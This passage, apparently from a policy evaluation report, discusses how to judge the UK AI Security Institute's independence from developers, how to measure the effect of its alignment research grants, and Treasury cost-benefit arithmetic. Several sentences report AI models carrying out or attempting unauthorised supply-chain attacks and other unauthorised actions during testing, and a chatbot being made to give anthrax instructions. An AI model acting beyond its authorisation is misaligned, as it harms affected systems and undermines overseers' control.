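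According to the same newspaper report, the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models that had some similarities to the British approach. This is weak evidence of British influence, because two governments facing the same problem may reach the same answer, and the idea could have come from CAISI, inside the American government. Emails or drafts that cited AISI's methods would be much stronger evidence.

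### Whether voluntary access makes AISI timid

All this evidence may be biased, because AISI depends on the companies it tests. In the Lords debate, the minister said that AISI gets early access because developers respect it very highly. Critics could reply that AISI therefore needs to keep that respect. If it embarrasses a developer, the developer can refuse to share its next model, so AISI may soften its findings, delay them, or keep them private. It may also be slow to complain when a developer ignores them. The public would then hear about the problems developers fixed, but seldom about the ones they refused to fix.

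AISI's links with the government may add to the pressure. AISI's job notice *AI Model Evaluations* says that the person who runs tests of the AI companies' models must get senior civil servants and ministers to agree to the reports. Those ministers may also want the companies to invest in Britain. Some details could be left out either for good reasons or because leaving them out is convenient. While a New York Times reporter watched, AISI's testers got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. That may have been the right decision, but it also spared the developer bad publicity.

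AISI publishes damaging results about companies it relies on, which is the best evidence that this reliance does not keep it quiet. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October, it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack during AISI's own testing.

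Developers would also lose something by withdrawing. AISI gives them expert testing and a credible outside opinion, and a company that withdrew after a bad report would probably have to explain itself to ministers and customers. The relationship also survived an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions during AISI's tests. AISI contained them within about an hour of detecting them, and OpenAI thanked AISI for its work and said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration. But if each side needs the other, each also has a reason to praise the other, so company posts that credit AISI need records to support them.

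On balance, the published failures show that dependence on developers hasn't stopped AISI from reporting problems, but they don't show how much it leaves out, because nobody outside can count the findings it withholds. An evaluator with security clearance could compare AISI's internal list of serious findings with what it published, and check the reason for each omission. Earlier drafts would show whether anyone had softened the wording, and at whose request. The evaluator could also look at AISI's reports on open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. If AISI reported flaws in those models faster and more bluntly than equally serious flaws in other models, that would suggest it was being gentle with the companies that grant it access.

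A legal right to test models would prevent developers from shutting AISI out. It might also lead them to hand over only what the law required, and to end the weekly meetings and shared tools that helped AISI find flaws. Whatever Parliament decides, AISI could help the evaluation by asking each developer to agree, before a test begins, that an evaluator may see the relevant repair records, when the developer doesn't yet know whether they will be flattering.

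## Comparing funded research with what would have happened anyway

A safety institute has dozens of grant holders and hundreds of applicants it turned down, so an evaluator can follow both groups for years and compare what they produce. The evaluator can use statistical methods that can't work for model testing, where the institute deals with only a handful of developers. Even so, the groups are small enough that the comparison could miss quite large effects.

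### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with over £15m, to fund this research outside government. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27m and AISI had named the first 60 projects, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1m, with an average of £450,000 per project.

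The winners come from 8 countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI put in £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. The other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Two other partners, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), spend British public money. Neither announcement gave AISI's own share.

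In February the government said a second round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The same source gives the size of the first round as "over" £27m and "over 60" projects. The founders of Resolution, a new alignment organisation started partly by AISI researchers, call it a £30m project. The February figures may therefore be slightly low, but not by enough to affect the calculations below.

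More than 800 teams applied to UK AISI's Alignment Project. AISI shortlisted 101 after assessing their relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and ability to deliver. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted team had four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor, before a panel that did not include the sponsors judged the final version. The 41 finalists who got no money are the best comparison group available. Comparing them with the 60 winners can show what the money and the support that came with it achieved, but not what the help with proposals achieved, because both groups received that help.

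### Why winners would have done better anyway

Because the panel favoured teams with strong track records, the winners could expect to publish more than the losers even without grants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without grants each winner would have published 3 good papers and each loser 2, and that a grant adds half a paper. The winners then publish 3.5 papers each and the losers 2, a gap three times the size of the grant's real effect. A more skilful panel makes the comparison more misleading, because it is better at picking teams that would have succeeded anyway.

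UK AISI's *Grants* tells applicants to the Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project, to offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The requirement is sensible, but anyone who wants the money will claim to meet it. The claim becomes useful only if AISI later finds out what the rejected applicants did.

### A lottery among equally good proposals

The cleanest comparison comes from drawing lots. Reviewers would fund the proposals they clearly want, reject those they clearly don't, and leave the ones they can't separate to chance. The British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council have both used partial lotteries of this kind. Within the drawn group, luck alone separates winners from losers, so the estimator is simple:

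Effect = average result of winners − average result of losers

If the draw takes place in several groups with different odds, the evaluator calculates the effect within each group and then averages.

For the Alignment Project, the panel could have picked 35 of the 101 finalists, turned down 16, and drawn lots for the last 25 grants among the remaining 50. (All these numbers except the 101 are invented.) If the experts can't tell two proposals apart, the choice between them is already arbitrary, and a lottery at least makes it possible to learn something from it, though ministers may dislike handing out public money by chance.

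To compare the winners and losers of a lottery, AISI needs results from both, but rejected applicants have little reason to stay in touch. If the only ones who answer a follow-up survey are those who succeeded without a grant, the grants will look less useful than they were. AISI could pay people to reply, or collect most of the results from public records. The estimate also covers only the borderline proposals, so it doesn't show what the grants did for the 35 that everyone wanted to fund.

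Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, so comparing them with the winners measures only the effect of AISI's decision, not the full effect of being funded. Suppose experts later grade the winners' work at 3.0 on average and the rejected applicants' at 2.4, and that 40% of the rejected applicants got equivalent funding from someone else. The effect of AISI's decision is 0.6. The effect of having the money, whoever paid, is 0.6 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.0. AISI should use the 0.6 to judge its own spending, because the other 0.4 would have happened without it.

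### Just above and just below the funding line

Regression discontinuity needs no lottery. It relies on the fact that a proposal scoring 71 is probably not much better than one scoring 69, even if the funding line at 70 gives money to one and nothing to the other. The evaluator plots later results against review scores, fits one line to the funded projects and another to the rest, and measures the jump between them at the funding line:

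Result = a + E × F + b × (S − L) + c × F × (S − L) + error

S is the review score and L is the funding line. F is 1 for a funded project and 0 for an unfunded one. The number a is the expected result of an unfunded project right at the line, b is how much results improve with each extra point of score below the line, and c is how much that slope changes above it. E is the effect of the grant. Evaluators usually drop projects far from the funding line because including them makes the fitted lines less reliable near it.

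In an invented example, funded projects average 3.8 on a quality scale and unfunded ones average 2.3, a gap of 1.5. At a score of 70, though, the line through the funded projects is at 3.1 and the line through the others is at 2.7, so the grant added 0.4 there. If grants help strong and weak proposals equally, the other 1.1 comes from differences that existed before the funding.

The estimate applies to projects near the funding line, the ones that a change in the budget would affect. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money did not influence the selection process and let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6m pays for about 12 projects, presumably those nearest the line. Regression discontinuity would therefore come close to measuring what that money bought.

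However, the method needs a single score and a single cutoff, and the Alignment Project may have had neither. Its guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a proposal that AISI ranked low could still win a grant because a partner liked it. The evaluator can partly solve this by using AISI's score and dividing the jump in results at AISI's cutoff by the jump in the chance of funding there. If results jump by 0.2 and the chance of funding rises from 30% to 80%, the effect of a grant is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Economists call this a fuzzy design. Its estimates are less precise, and it can't produce one if the chance of funding doesn't jump at any score.

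Reviewers can also bias the comparison by raising a favoured proposal's score to get it past the funding cutoff. Many scores just above 70 and very few just below would be a sign of this.

### Matching

When there was no lottery or clear score cutoff, an evaluator can pair each funded applicant with a similar unsuccessful one. The two might work in the same field, be at the same career stage, and have similar publication records and review scores. The estimated effect of funding is the average difference in outcomes within the pairs.

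Matching needs only good records, but it fails when winners and losers differ in ways the records don't show. Two economists may have equally strong publications, while one has spent the past year talking to alignment researchers and the other first heard of the subject from the grant advertisement. Reviewers could probably see that difference in the proposals, but an evaluator working from CVs would miss it and credit the grant with the first economist's head start. Looking for matches among people who never applied makes the problem worse, because most of them had no plans to work on alignment.

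Some winners have no similar rejected finalist to be compared with. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system designed to judge the reliability of information and explain its reasoning. No rejected finalist is likely to resemble an organisation led by one of the most famous researchers in AI.

The evaluator can test the matches by comparing the pairs in the years before the grants. If the winners' work was already improving faster, the pairs weren't well matched. Passing the test is reassuring, but it would miss a difference that only starts to matter after the grant.

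### Synthetic control

The other three designs compare people or projects. Synthetic control compares something larger, such as a whole research topic or country, with a weighted mixture of others. The evaluator chooses weights that make the mixture follow the same path as the funded topic before the money arrived, then watches whether the two separate afterwards:

Effect in a given year = actual result − (w₁ × topic 1 + w₂ × topic 2 + …)

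The weights can't be negative and they add up to 1. Suppose researchers published 40 papers a year on the mathematical theory of alignment before the programme, while two similar topics had 60 and 20. Equal weights give a mixture of 40, the same as alignment theory. A real study would need to match several years. Three years later the two topics have 80 and 30 papers a year, so the mixture is 55. If alignment theory has 70, the estimated effect is 15 papers a year.

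To check whether the gap of 15 could be due to chance, the evaluator repeats the calculation for topics that got no money. If alignment theory has the largest gap among 20 topics, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

This design can pick up effects on people who never received a grant, which the others miss. But it needs several years of steady data from before the programme, and topics or countries that the programme did not fund. Comparing Britain with other countries won't work, since the Alignment Project paid for research in 8 of them. Comparing topics is more promising, but the evaluator would have to assume that nothing else affected alignment theory at the same time. In 2026 Resolution received $160m for this sort of research, more than four times the value of the Alignment Project. A surge in papers after that could have resulted from either source of funding.

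### How small an effect 60 projects can reveal

Even a perfect lottery can miss a real effect if it involves too few projects, because luck makes individual results vary so much. Statisticians measure that variation in standard deviations. With the usual 1-in-20 limit on mistaking luck for an effect (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power), the smallest effect a study can detect is:

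Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of funded and unfunded projects, and the result is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power.

With 60 funded and 60 unfunded projects, the smallest detectable effect is 0.51 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the typical funded project ahead of about 70% of the unfunded ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a researcher still works on alignment two years later, it would mean a rise from 50% to about 75%. Grants might well have an effect that large on whether a project happens at all, but a smaller improvement in research quality would probably go undetected.

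The Alignment Project has only 41 unfunded finalists, and the other designs need more cases than a lottery does.

| Design | Funded and unfunded projects | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery over all places | 60 and 60 | 0.51 |
| Lottery over all places, using the real numbers | 60 and 41 | 0.57 |
| Lottery among borderline proposals only | 25 and 25 | 0.79 |
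| Regression discontinuity | 60 and 60 | 0.85 |
| Regression discontinuity, using the real numbers | 60 and 41 | about 0.9 |

Regression discontinuity is less precise than a lottery because high scores and funding go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If scores follow a bell curve and the funding cutoff is in the middle, the method needs about 2.75 times as many projects as a lottery to be equally precise, or about 330 to match a lottery with 120. This assumes that straight lines fit the data well across the whole range of scores. If the evaluator can rely only on projects near the cutoff, the method needs more projects.

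If applicants' past records explain half the variation in their later results, adjusting for those records cuts the 0.51 to 0.36. AISI already has most of this information, because each team is asked to list its five most relevant research outputs in the application form.

The larger remedy is to pool results from several rounds or funders. UK AISI reported that its earlier Systemic Safety Grants drew over 300 applications, of which reviewers shortlisted 82 and funded 20. Comparing winners with losing finalists within that programme and within the Alignment Project, then averaging the two results, would reduce the smallest detectable effect from 0.57 to about 0.45. Five rounds the size of the Alignment Project's would reduce it to 0.25. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many projects, so a single extra round makes only a modest difference.

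Pooling has difficulties too. The systemic grants were for protecting infrastructure and society from AI risks, and an average across both programmes might not be accurate for either. Somebody who lost in one programme and won in another would be in both the funded and unfunded groups. Funders would also have to grade results on the same scale and share confidential review scores. AISI could make this sharing possible at almost no cost by asking every future applicant for permission to share their scores and follow their work, whether or not they win.

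### What other research grants achieved

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. They used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design because the NIH sometimes funded proposals below the funding cutoff and rejected others above it. A standard grant, worth about $1.7m, led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren thought the effect was small because researchers who didn't get an NIH grant usually found other funding.

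AISI could not detect a 7% effect in its data. A few people publish a great deal, so the standard deviation of researchers' output is plausibly about as large as the average. If so, a 7% effect equals 0.07 standard deviations, and a lottery would need about 3,200 funded and 3,200 unfunded projects to detect it.

Sabrina Howell found much larger effects in *Financing Innovation* (2017). The US Department of Energy ranks small firms that compete for research grants. Howell compared firms just above and below the cutoff for funding in many competitions, using data on more than 7,000 applicants. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue, and was most helpful to firms that had trouble raising money. A second grant, of about $1m, had much smaller effects. Howell concluded that the first grant worked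 because it paid for a prototype.

The two studies suggest that a grant has the most effect on researchers who have no other source of funding. The Alignment Project probably falls between the two cases. Its winners include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, who can find money for research, but perhaps not for research on alignment. The grants may well have little effect on their total output, as in the NIH study, but a large effect on what they study. An evaluator who counted all their papers would miss the change in topic.

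Counting only what grant holders produce can also miss the benefit to everyone else. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looked for that benefit in patents by drug and biotechnology companies. At the NIH, committees score proposals from several disease institutes together, but each institute funds its own proposals until its budget runs out. Two areas of research with equally good scores can therefore get different amounts of money for reasons unrelated to their promise. The study compared such areas and found that an extra $10m led to between two and three additional company patents, many of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

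AISI can't copy that design because it doesn't have dozens of budgets and decades of patents. But the finding is a reason not to give up on a grant just because the intended user never used the result.

In their review for DSIT, Rosemberg and colleagues at the consultancy Technopolis found that few British evaluations of research, as opposed to innovation, used a counterfactual. This is probably partly because innovation grants go to companies, whose sales and staff numbers appear in official records, while the results of research are harder to trace. Another consultancy, Frontier Economics, reviewed the wider economic literature for the government in *Rates of return to investment in science and innovation* (2014) and concluded that the total benefit of research and development to society is typically two to three times the return to whoever paid for it. That is a good reason for governments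 to fund research, but AISI can't use an average across the economy to judge whether these 60 projects were a good choice.

### What to count as good alignment research

All of these designs need a result to compare. Citations are free and easy to count, but they are a poor measure here because a paper gets cited more when many other people are working on the same thing, which favours fashionable topics. The founders of Resolution argue that safety research inside AI companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. If they are right, a competent variation on a popular experiment will collect more citations than a new theory that only a dozen people can follow.

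The problem is worse for research meant as insurance. OpenAI said it wanted to support work that would matter even if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. As long as those methods keep working, hardly anyone will cite the alternatives, however useful they would be if the methods failed.

Counting papers is no better, because AI tools have made them easier to produce. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), which the Alignment Project helped to fund, acknowledges that the researchers used AI, under their supervision, to find literature, develop ideas, run experiments and draft sections. If other teams work the same way, the number of papers per grant will rise whether or not the grants achieve more.

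Expert grading is a better main measure. Several experts would grade the best alignment work each finalist produced in the three years after the decision, without knowing who got a grant. Finalists who did no alignment work would score zero, because leaving them out would remove the cases where the grant mattered most, those where being turned down ended the project.

Experts often disagree when grading research, which makes effects harder to detect. Suppose a grant's true effect is 0.6 standard deviations, and two experts' grades of the same work have a correlation of 0.4. With one grader per project, the measured effect shrinks to about 0.38, too small to detect reliably by comparing two groups of 60 projects. Averaging the grades of five experts raises it to about 0.53, which is just detectable. Paying for more graders is therefore a cheap substitute for funding more projects, up to a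 point.

It will be difficult to keep the graders from knowing which projects were funded, because AISI has published the list of winners, papers thank their funders, and the field is small. Bengio, for instance, founded one of the winning organisations and sits on the Project's advisory board. The evaluator can remove names and acknowledgements, summarise each piece of work in a standard format, and recruit some graders from neighbouring subjects. Afterwards, each grader should guess which projects had grants. If they guess much better than chance, their grades may reflect what they think of AISI's choices.

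Three other measures cover things that graders may judge badly.

- **Use by developers.** The best evidence would be a dated record showing that a company changed how it trains or monitors a model because of the research, which an evaluator can examine with contribution analysis. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped to pay for the Project, so they have a reason to speak well of it. This measure also undervalues negative results. A proof that a popular safety method can't work might be the most useful thing the Project ever pays for, and no company would "adopt" it.
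- **Replication.** Another team repeats the main experiment or checks the proof. Doing this for all 60 projects would be expensive, but a random sample of 15 funded and 15 unfunded ones would give a rough idea of how often results hold up. The sample is too small to reveal anything but a huge difference between the two groups.
- **Staying in the field.** The Project invited applications from people just beginning to explore alignment. For them, a fair test is whether they still work on it two years after the money stops. Somebody who stays isn't necessarily doing good work, so this needs to go with the grades.

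The Project's existing paperwork won't provide these comparisons. Grant holders get paid monthly after reporting on their milestones, and at the end they write a report that the Alignment Project team checks against the agreed outcomes. AISI will learn a great deal about the 60 winners this way, but nothing about the 41 losing finalists. The people who ran the programme will also be judging its results.

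### Moving researchers instead of adding them

A grant can pay for excellent research and still add little to the total, if the researchers would have done equally useful work without it. Economists call this displacement. It is a particular danger in alignment, where experienced people are scarce. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams limits how much of the available money can be used, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

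Suppose the 60 projects employ 120 researchers, and 70 of them would otherwise have been doing equally good alignment work elsewhere. Then the Project has added 50 researchers to the field. It has added more if the 70 researchers' old employers can replace them, and fewer if the other 50 would soon have moved into alignment anyway.

Comparing winners with losers doesn't reveal displacement and can make it look like success. Suppose a winner hires a researcher away from a losing finalist, and that person produces one paper a year wherever they work. The winner gains a paper a year and the loser loses one, so the measured gap grows by two papers while the total stays the same. An evaluator therefore needs to ask where each funded project's staff came from and what happened to the posts they left.

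Recruiting from other subjects mostly avoids taking researchers away from other alignment work. AISI chose projects in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. When an economics professor turns to alignment, no other alignment project loses a researcher. Economics does lose some of the professor's time, though that may be a very good exchange.

Some researchers have left AISI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, set up Resolution with colleagues from the alignment team that ran the Project and researchers from Timaeus, an alignment non-profit. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and will have a large base in Berkeley, California. AISI has not said why it isn't repeating the Project this year, so linking that decision to the departures would be a guess. But AISI also offered grant holders advice from its own alignment experts, and an evaluator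 should check whether grant holders still get it.

Resolution could also count in AISI's favour. Its founders say that one of their main reasons for joining forces was having worked together while some were at AISI and others at Timaeus. If AISI's spending helped to create a larger and better-funded organisation, that may be among its more important results, even though the government lost the staff. But Irving might have started something similar in 2024 if AISI had never hired him. Asking him would be the place to start, though he would have to reconstruct what he might have done several years ago.

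### Whether the partners' money was additional

Partners' contributions to the fund are additional only if they would not otherwise have gone to similar research. The fund started with £15m and had grown to £27m by February. If, hypothetically, £8m of that £12m increase would have reached alignment researchers anyway, AISI attracted £4m of additional money.

Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, says that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which the research organisation CIFAR runs, funded two of Amii's projects in the coalition. That programme exists to fund AI safety research, so it might well have spent the money on similar projects anyway. AISI may still have helped it choose better ones.

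OpenAI's £5.6m is harder to judge. OpenAI praised the Project's large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Finding and checking those proposals itself would have taken time and money, so OpenAI may have given more to outside researchers than it would have without AISI's help. The money from UKRI and ARIA may be new to alignment research, but it comes from the same taxpayers as AISI's budget, so a British evaluator should count it as a public cost, not as outside money that AISI attracted.

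Having partners also makes it easy to count the same result twice. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* thanks both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. If each funder counts the whole paper, their combined total will include it twice. Dividing the credit according to how much each paid would prevent this, but it wouldn't show whether the work would have continued if either had withdrawn.

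Other funding has grown a lot since the Project began. In the year before its launch, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's £27m, or about $36m, was three times that. Since then, Coefficient Giving has made its largest ever AI safety grant, $160m to Resolution, and says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is making bigger grants and deciding on them faster. The whole process for the Resolution grant took six weeks, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. About $108m of the grant is guaranteed, including a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

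A good project that AISI turned down in late 2025 may therefore have found another funder in 2026. That would be good for alignment, but it would shrink the measured difference between funded and rejected projects. It also suggests that an identical round in 2027, when money may be plentiful and researchers even scarcer, would add less research beyond what would have happened anyway than the first round did. Training new researchers, or recruiting them from other subjects, might then achieve more than giving more grants to people who already have offers.

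AISI could learn a good deal about this now by asking the 41 losing finalists what became of their proposals. Suppose 12 had gone ahead in full with other funding. That would be 29%, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 44%. The winners had impressed the panel more, so they would probably have found other funding at least as often. In that case, AISI's grants were decisive for at most about 70% of the projects it funded, and some of the remaining 30% might still have started later or on a smaller scale without them.

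## Weighing the benefits against the cost

Even if an evaluator shows that AISI's reports led to earlier repairs, or that its grants paid for research nobody else would have funded, the Treasury will still want to know whether the results were worth the money. AISI's cost is roughly known, but its main benefit is a lower chance of disasters that have never happened, and experts disagree about how likely those disasters are and how much damage they would do.

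### How the Treasury compares costs and benefits

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* when they propose significant spending. It covers decisions about the future, but an evaluator can use its arithmetic afterwards, with actual results instead of forecasts.

The analyst adds up the costs and benefits to everyone who lives in the UK, pricing as many as possible. Later amounts count for less, because people prefer to have benefits sooner. The standard reduction, or discount, is 3.5% a year after inflation, so a benefit of £1,000 in five years' time counts as £842 today. Two numbers then summarise the result:

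Net present social value = benefits − costs

Benefit-cost ratio = benefits / costs

A programme that costs £66m and brings benefits of £132m has a net value of £66m and a ratio of 2.

AISI's benefit-cost ratio depends heavily on assumptions about how much harm a disaster would do and how much the institute reduces its probability. Suppose an optimist thinks AISI cuts the yearly chance of a £100bn disaster by 1 percentage point. That is worth £1bn a year, which gives a ratio of about 15 on a budget of £66m. A sceptic thinks the disaster would cost £10bn and that AISI cuts its yearly chance by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth £1m a year and gives a ratio of about 0.015. Their ratios differ by a factor of 1,000 because their estimates differ tenfold for the harm and a hundredfold for the reduction in probability. Averaging the two ratios gives about 7.6, which neither person believes and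 which comes almost entirely from the optimist's estimate.

The Treasury warns officials not to rely on the ratio. They must not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below some threshold, and even a ratio below 1 can be good value if the proposal has large benefits that can't be given a monetary value. They also shouldn't use ratios to compare programmes with different objectives, so a ratio of 3 for a road and 2 for AISI would not show that the road was the better choice. But HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a "continued over-emphasis" on these ratios among the problems it is trying to fix.

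HM Treasury also accepts that officials generally can't put a price on national security. They typically assess defence proposals by cost-effectiveness, comparing what each option delivers for the money. AISI could do the same for parts of its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that £4m spent on more testers would avoid 2,000 days of exposure to serious flaws, while £1m in rewards for outsiders who report flaws would avoid 800. The testers avoid 500 days per £1m and the rewards avoid 800, so the rewards are better value if the flaws are equally dangerous. AISI can make that choice without putting a price on a disaster, but the comparison can't show whether either option is worth paying for.

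### How much AISI would have to achieve

When people can't agree on how large a benefit is, an analyst can calculate how large it would need to be. HM Treasury calls this a switching value, and suggests it for benefits that officials can't price. For AISI, the calculation is:

Break-even cut in yearly probability = yearly cost / harm

With a budget of £66m, AISI pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that does £10bn of harm by 0.66 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.34%. If officials valued each prevented death at £2m (a round number for illustration), £10bn would correspond to 5,000 deaths.

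| Harm | Cut in yearly probability needed to justify £66m | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| £1bn | 6.6 percentage points | about 1 in 15 |
| £10bn | 0.66 points | about 1 in 150 |
| £100bn | 0.066 points | about 1 in 1,500 |
| £1tn | 0.0066 points | about 1 in 15,000 |

If the worst plausible harm is £1bn, AISI can't justify its budget by preventing it unless the yearly chance of that harm would otherwise be at least 6.6%. At 6.6%, the institute would have to eliminate the risk completely. Anyone who supports the spending must therefore believe either that much larger harms are possible or that AISI prevents many smaller ones.

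If the possible loss is £1tn, the case for AISI is hard to support or refute, because no evaluator could detect a cut in risk of 1 in 15,000. Almost any programme that claims to reduce the same danger could also pass this test. HM Treasury tells officials to consider rare, extreme risks and notes that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss them. That is a good reason to include such risks, but a budget justified only by them rests on judgement.

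Evidence is most useful between these extremes, because an analyst can split the required cut in risk into parts. Suppose the yearly chance of a £10bn disaster caused with the help of AI is 5%, and half of such disasters would involve a model that AISI tests. In 40% of those cases, AISI finds a weakness that the developer would have missed. Half of the resulting fixes stop the attacker, and in the other half the attacker switches to another model. The cut is then 5% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the 0.66 needed. AISI would break even if the harm were £13.2bn, or if it found such a weakness in 53% of cases.

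All those numbers are invented, but a critic who rejects the conclusion now has to say which one is wrong. Retests and developers' own lists of flaws can provide evidence about the 40%, but the 5% will remain a matter of opinion.

The choice of what to count can matter as much as the evidence. Under the Treasury's rules, only harm to UK residents normally counts. If they would suffer a tenth of the harm from a £10bn worldwide disaster, only £1bn counts, and the required cut rises from 0.66 points to 6.6. But AISI also works on other dangers. If its work on crime saved £16m a year, preventing disasters would have to justify only the other £50m, and the required cut would fall from 0.66 points to 0.5.

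A fix that only delays a disaster is worth much less than one that prevents it. At an annual discount rate of 3.5%, postponing a £10bn disaster by a year is worth about £340m, so AISI would need a 20% chance each year of achieving such a delay to justify spending £66m. The delay is worth far more if defenders use it to prepare. AISI's value for money therefore depends partly on what other agencies do with the time it gives them.

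Ministers deciding whether to expand AISI also need to assess the extra spending separately from the whole budget. The first £60m might pay for testing every leading model, and the next £40m for testing minor ones. If the harm would cost £10bn, the extra £40m has to cut its yearly probability by a further 0.4 percentage points to break even, however much the first £60m achieved. Money already spent should not affect the decision.

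### What a test result is worth

The value of information is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be for having a piece of information before deciding. For a test that informs a decision about a model:

Value of the test = expected cost of the best choice without it − expected cost with it

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody acts, the harm will cost £1bn. Preventing the harm completely costs £150m, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Without a test, the best choice is to do nothing, because the expected cost of doing nothing is £100m (10% of £1bn) and acting costs £150m.

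A perfect test would let the decision-maker pay for prevention only when needed. The expected cost would be 10% of £150m, or £15m, so the test would be worth £85m.

Now suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The chance of a correct warning is 8% and the chance of a false alarm is 9%, so there is a 17% chance of paying £150m, which costs £25.5m on average. There is also a 2% chance that the test misses a dangerous model, which adds £20m. The total is £45.5m, so the test is worth £54.5m before running costs.

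If nobody would act on the result, the expected cost stays at £100m and the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If the decision-maker would act on half of the warnings, the test is worth about £27m, half of what it would be worth if they acted on all of them. Any estimate of what testing is worth should therefore include the share of findings that lead to action.

The value also depends on what the decision-maker believed beforehand. The table uses the same imperfect test throughout.

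| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £10m | £10m | £0 |
| 10% | £100m | £45.5m | £54.5m |
| 15% | £150m | £60.8m | £89.3m |
| 30% | £150m | £106.5m | £43.5m |
| 50% | £150m | £150m | £0 |

If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous before testing, a warning raises that chance to only 7.5%, which is too low to justify spending £150m on prevention. The sensible choice is therefore to do nothing, whatever the test finds. At 50%, a model that passes still has an 18% chance of being dangerous, so the sensible choice is to pay for prevention anyway. The test is most valuable at 15%, where doing nothing and paying for prevention would have the same expected cost without it. At 30%, its benefit comes from avoiding an unnecessary £150m when a model is safe. AISI should therefore test models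 where the result could change the decision, and these may not be the ones that worry it most.

The example so far has had a single decision-maker, but a developer would pay for prevention while the public would suffer most of the harm. Suppose the developer expects to bear 10% of the £1bn, through lawsuits and lost customers. Ignoring a dangerous model would cost it £100m and preventing the harm would cost it £150m, so even a perfect test would give it no financial reason to act. The £85m benefit to society would then depend on the developer's conscience or on pressure from the government.

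The example also ignores the developer's own testing. Suppose the developer has run a test as good as AISI's and acts on the result. Only 2.4% of the models that pass would then be dangerous. Testing those models again would reduce the expected cost by £1.45m, compared with £54.5m if nobody had tested before, because the second test would mostly add false alarms. If AISI could cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the second test would be worth about £12.4m. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests tend to miss the same dangers, AISI's test would add even less.

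AISI is likely to be most useful where developers test badly or ignore their own results, or where it knows something they don't, such as secret intelligence about how attackers work. Repeating a careful developer's test with the same methods could cost more than it is worth.

### The full cost

AISI's £66m pays for staff, computing, contracts and grants, but HM Treasury tells officials to count costs to everyone in the country, not just the government. DSIT's *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)* (2025), a plan for evaluating an international research fund, likewise includes money from private partners. By that standard, the cost of the Alignment Project includes what OpenAI and other companies put into it.

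All the amounts in this table except the budget are invented.

| Cost | Who bears it | How to estimate it | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, computing, contracts and grants | Taxpayers | Accounts, including pensions and employer's taxes | £66m |
| Developers' time | Developers | Hours spent arranging access, meeting testers and making repairs | £8m |
| Delayed releases | Developers and users | Days of delay × the value of a day's use | £10m |
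| Talent drawn from other work | Other employers and the public | What the work would have been worth elsewhere, minus AISI's pay | £12m |
| Harm done by testing | Anyone a model can reach | Probability × damage | £4m |
| Total | | | £100m |

With these numbers, the required cut in the yearly chance of a £10bn disaster rises from 0.66 percentage points to 1. An analyst who counts only AISI's budget would overstate the institute's cost-effectiveness by about half.

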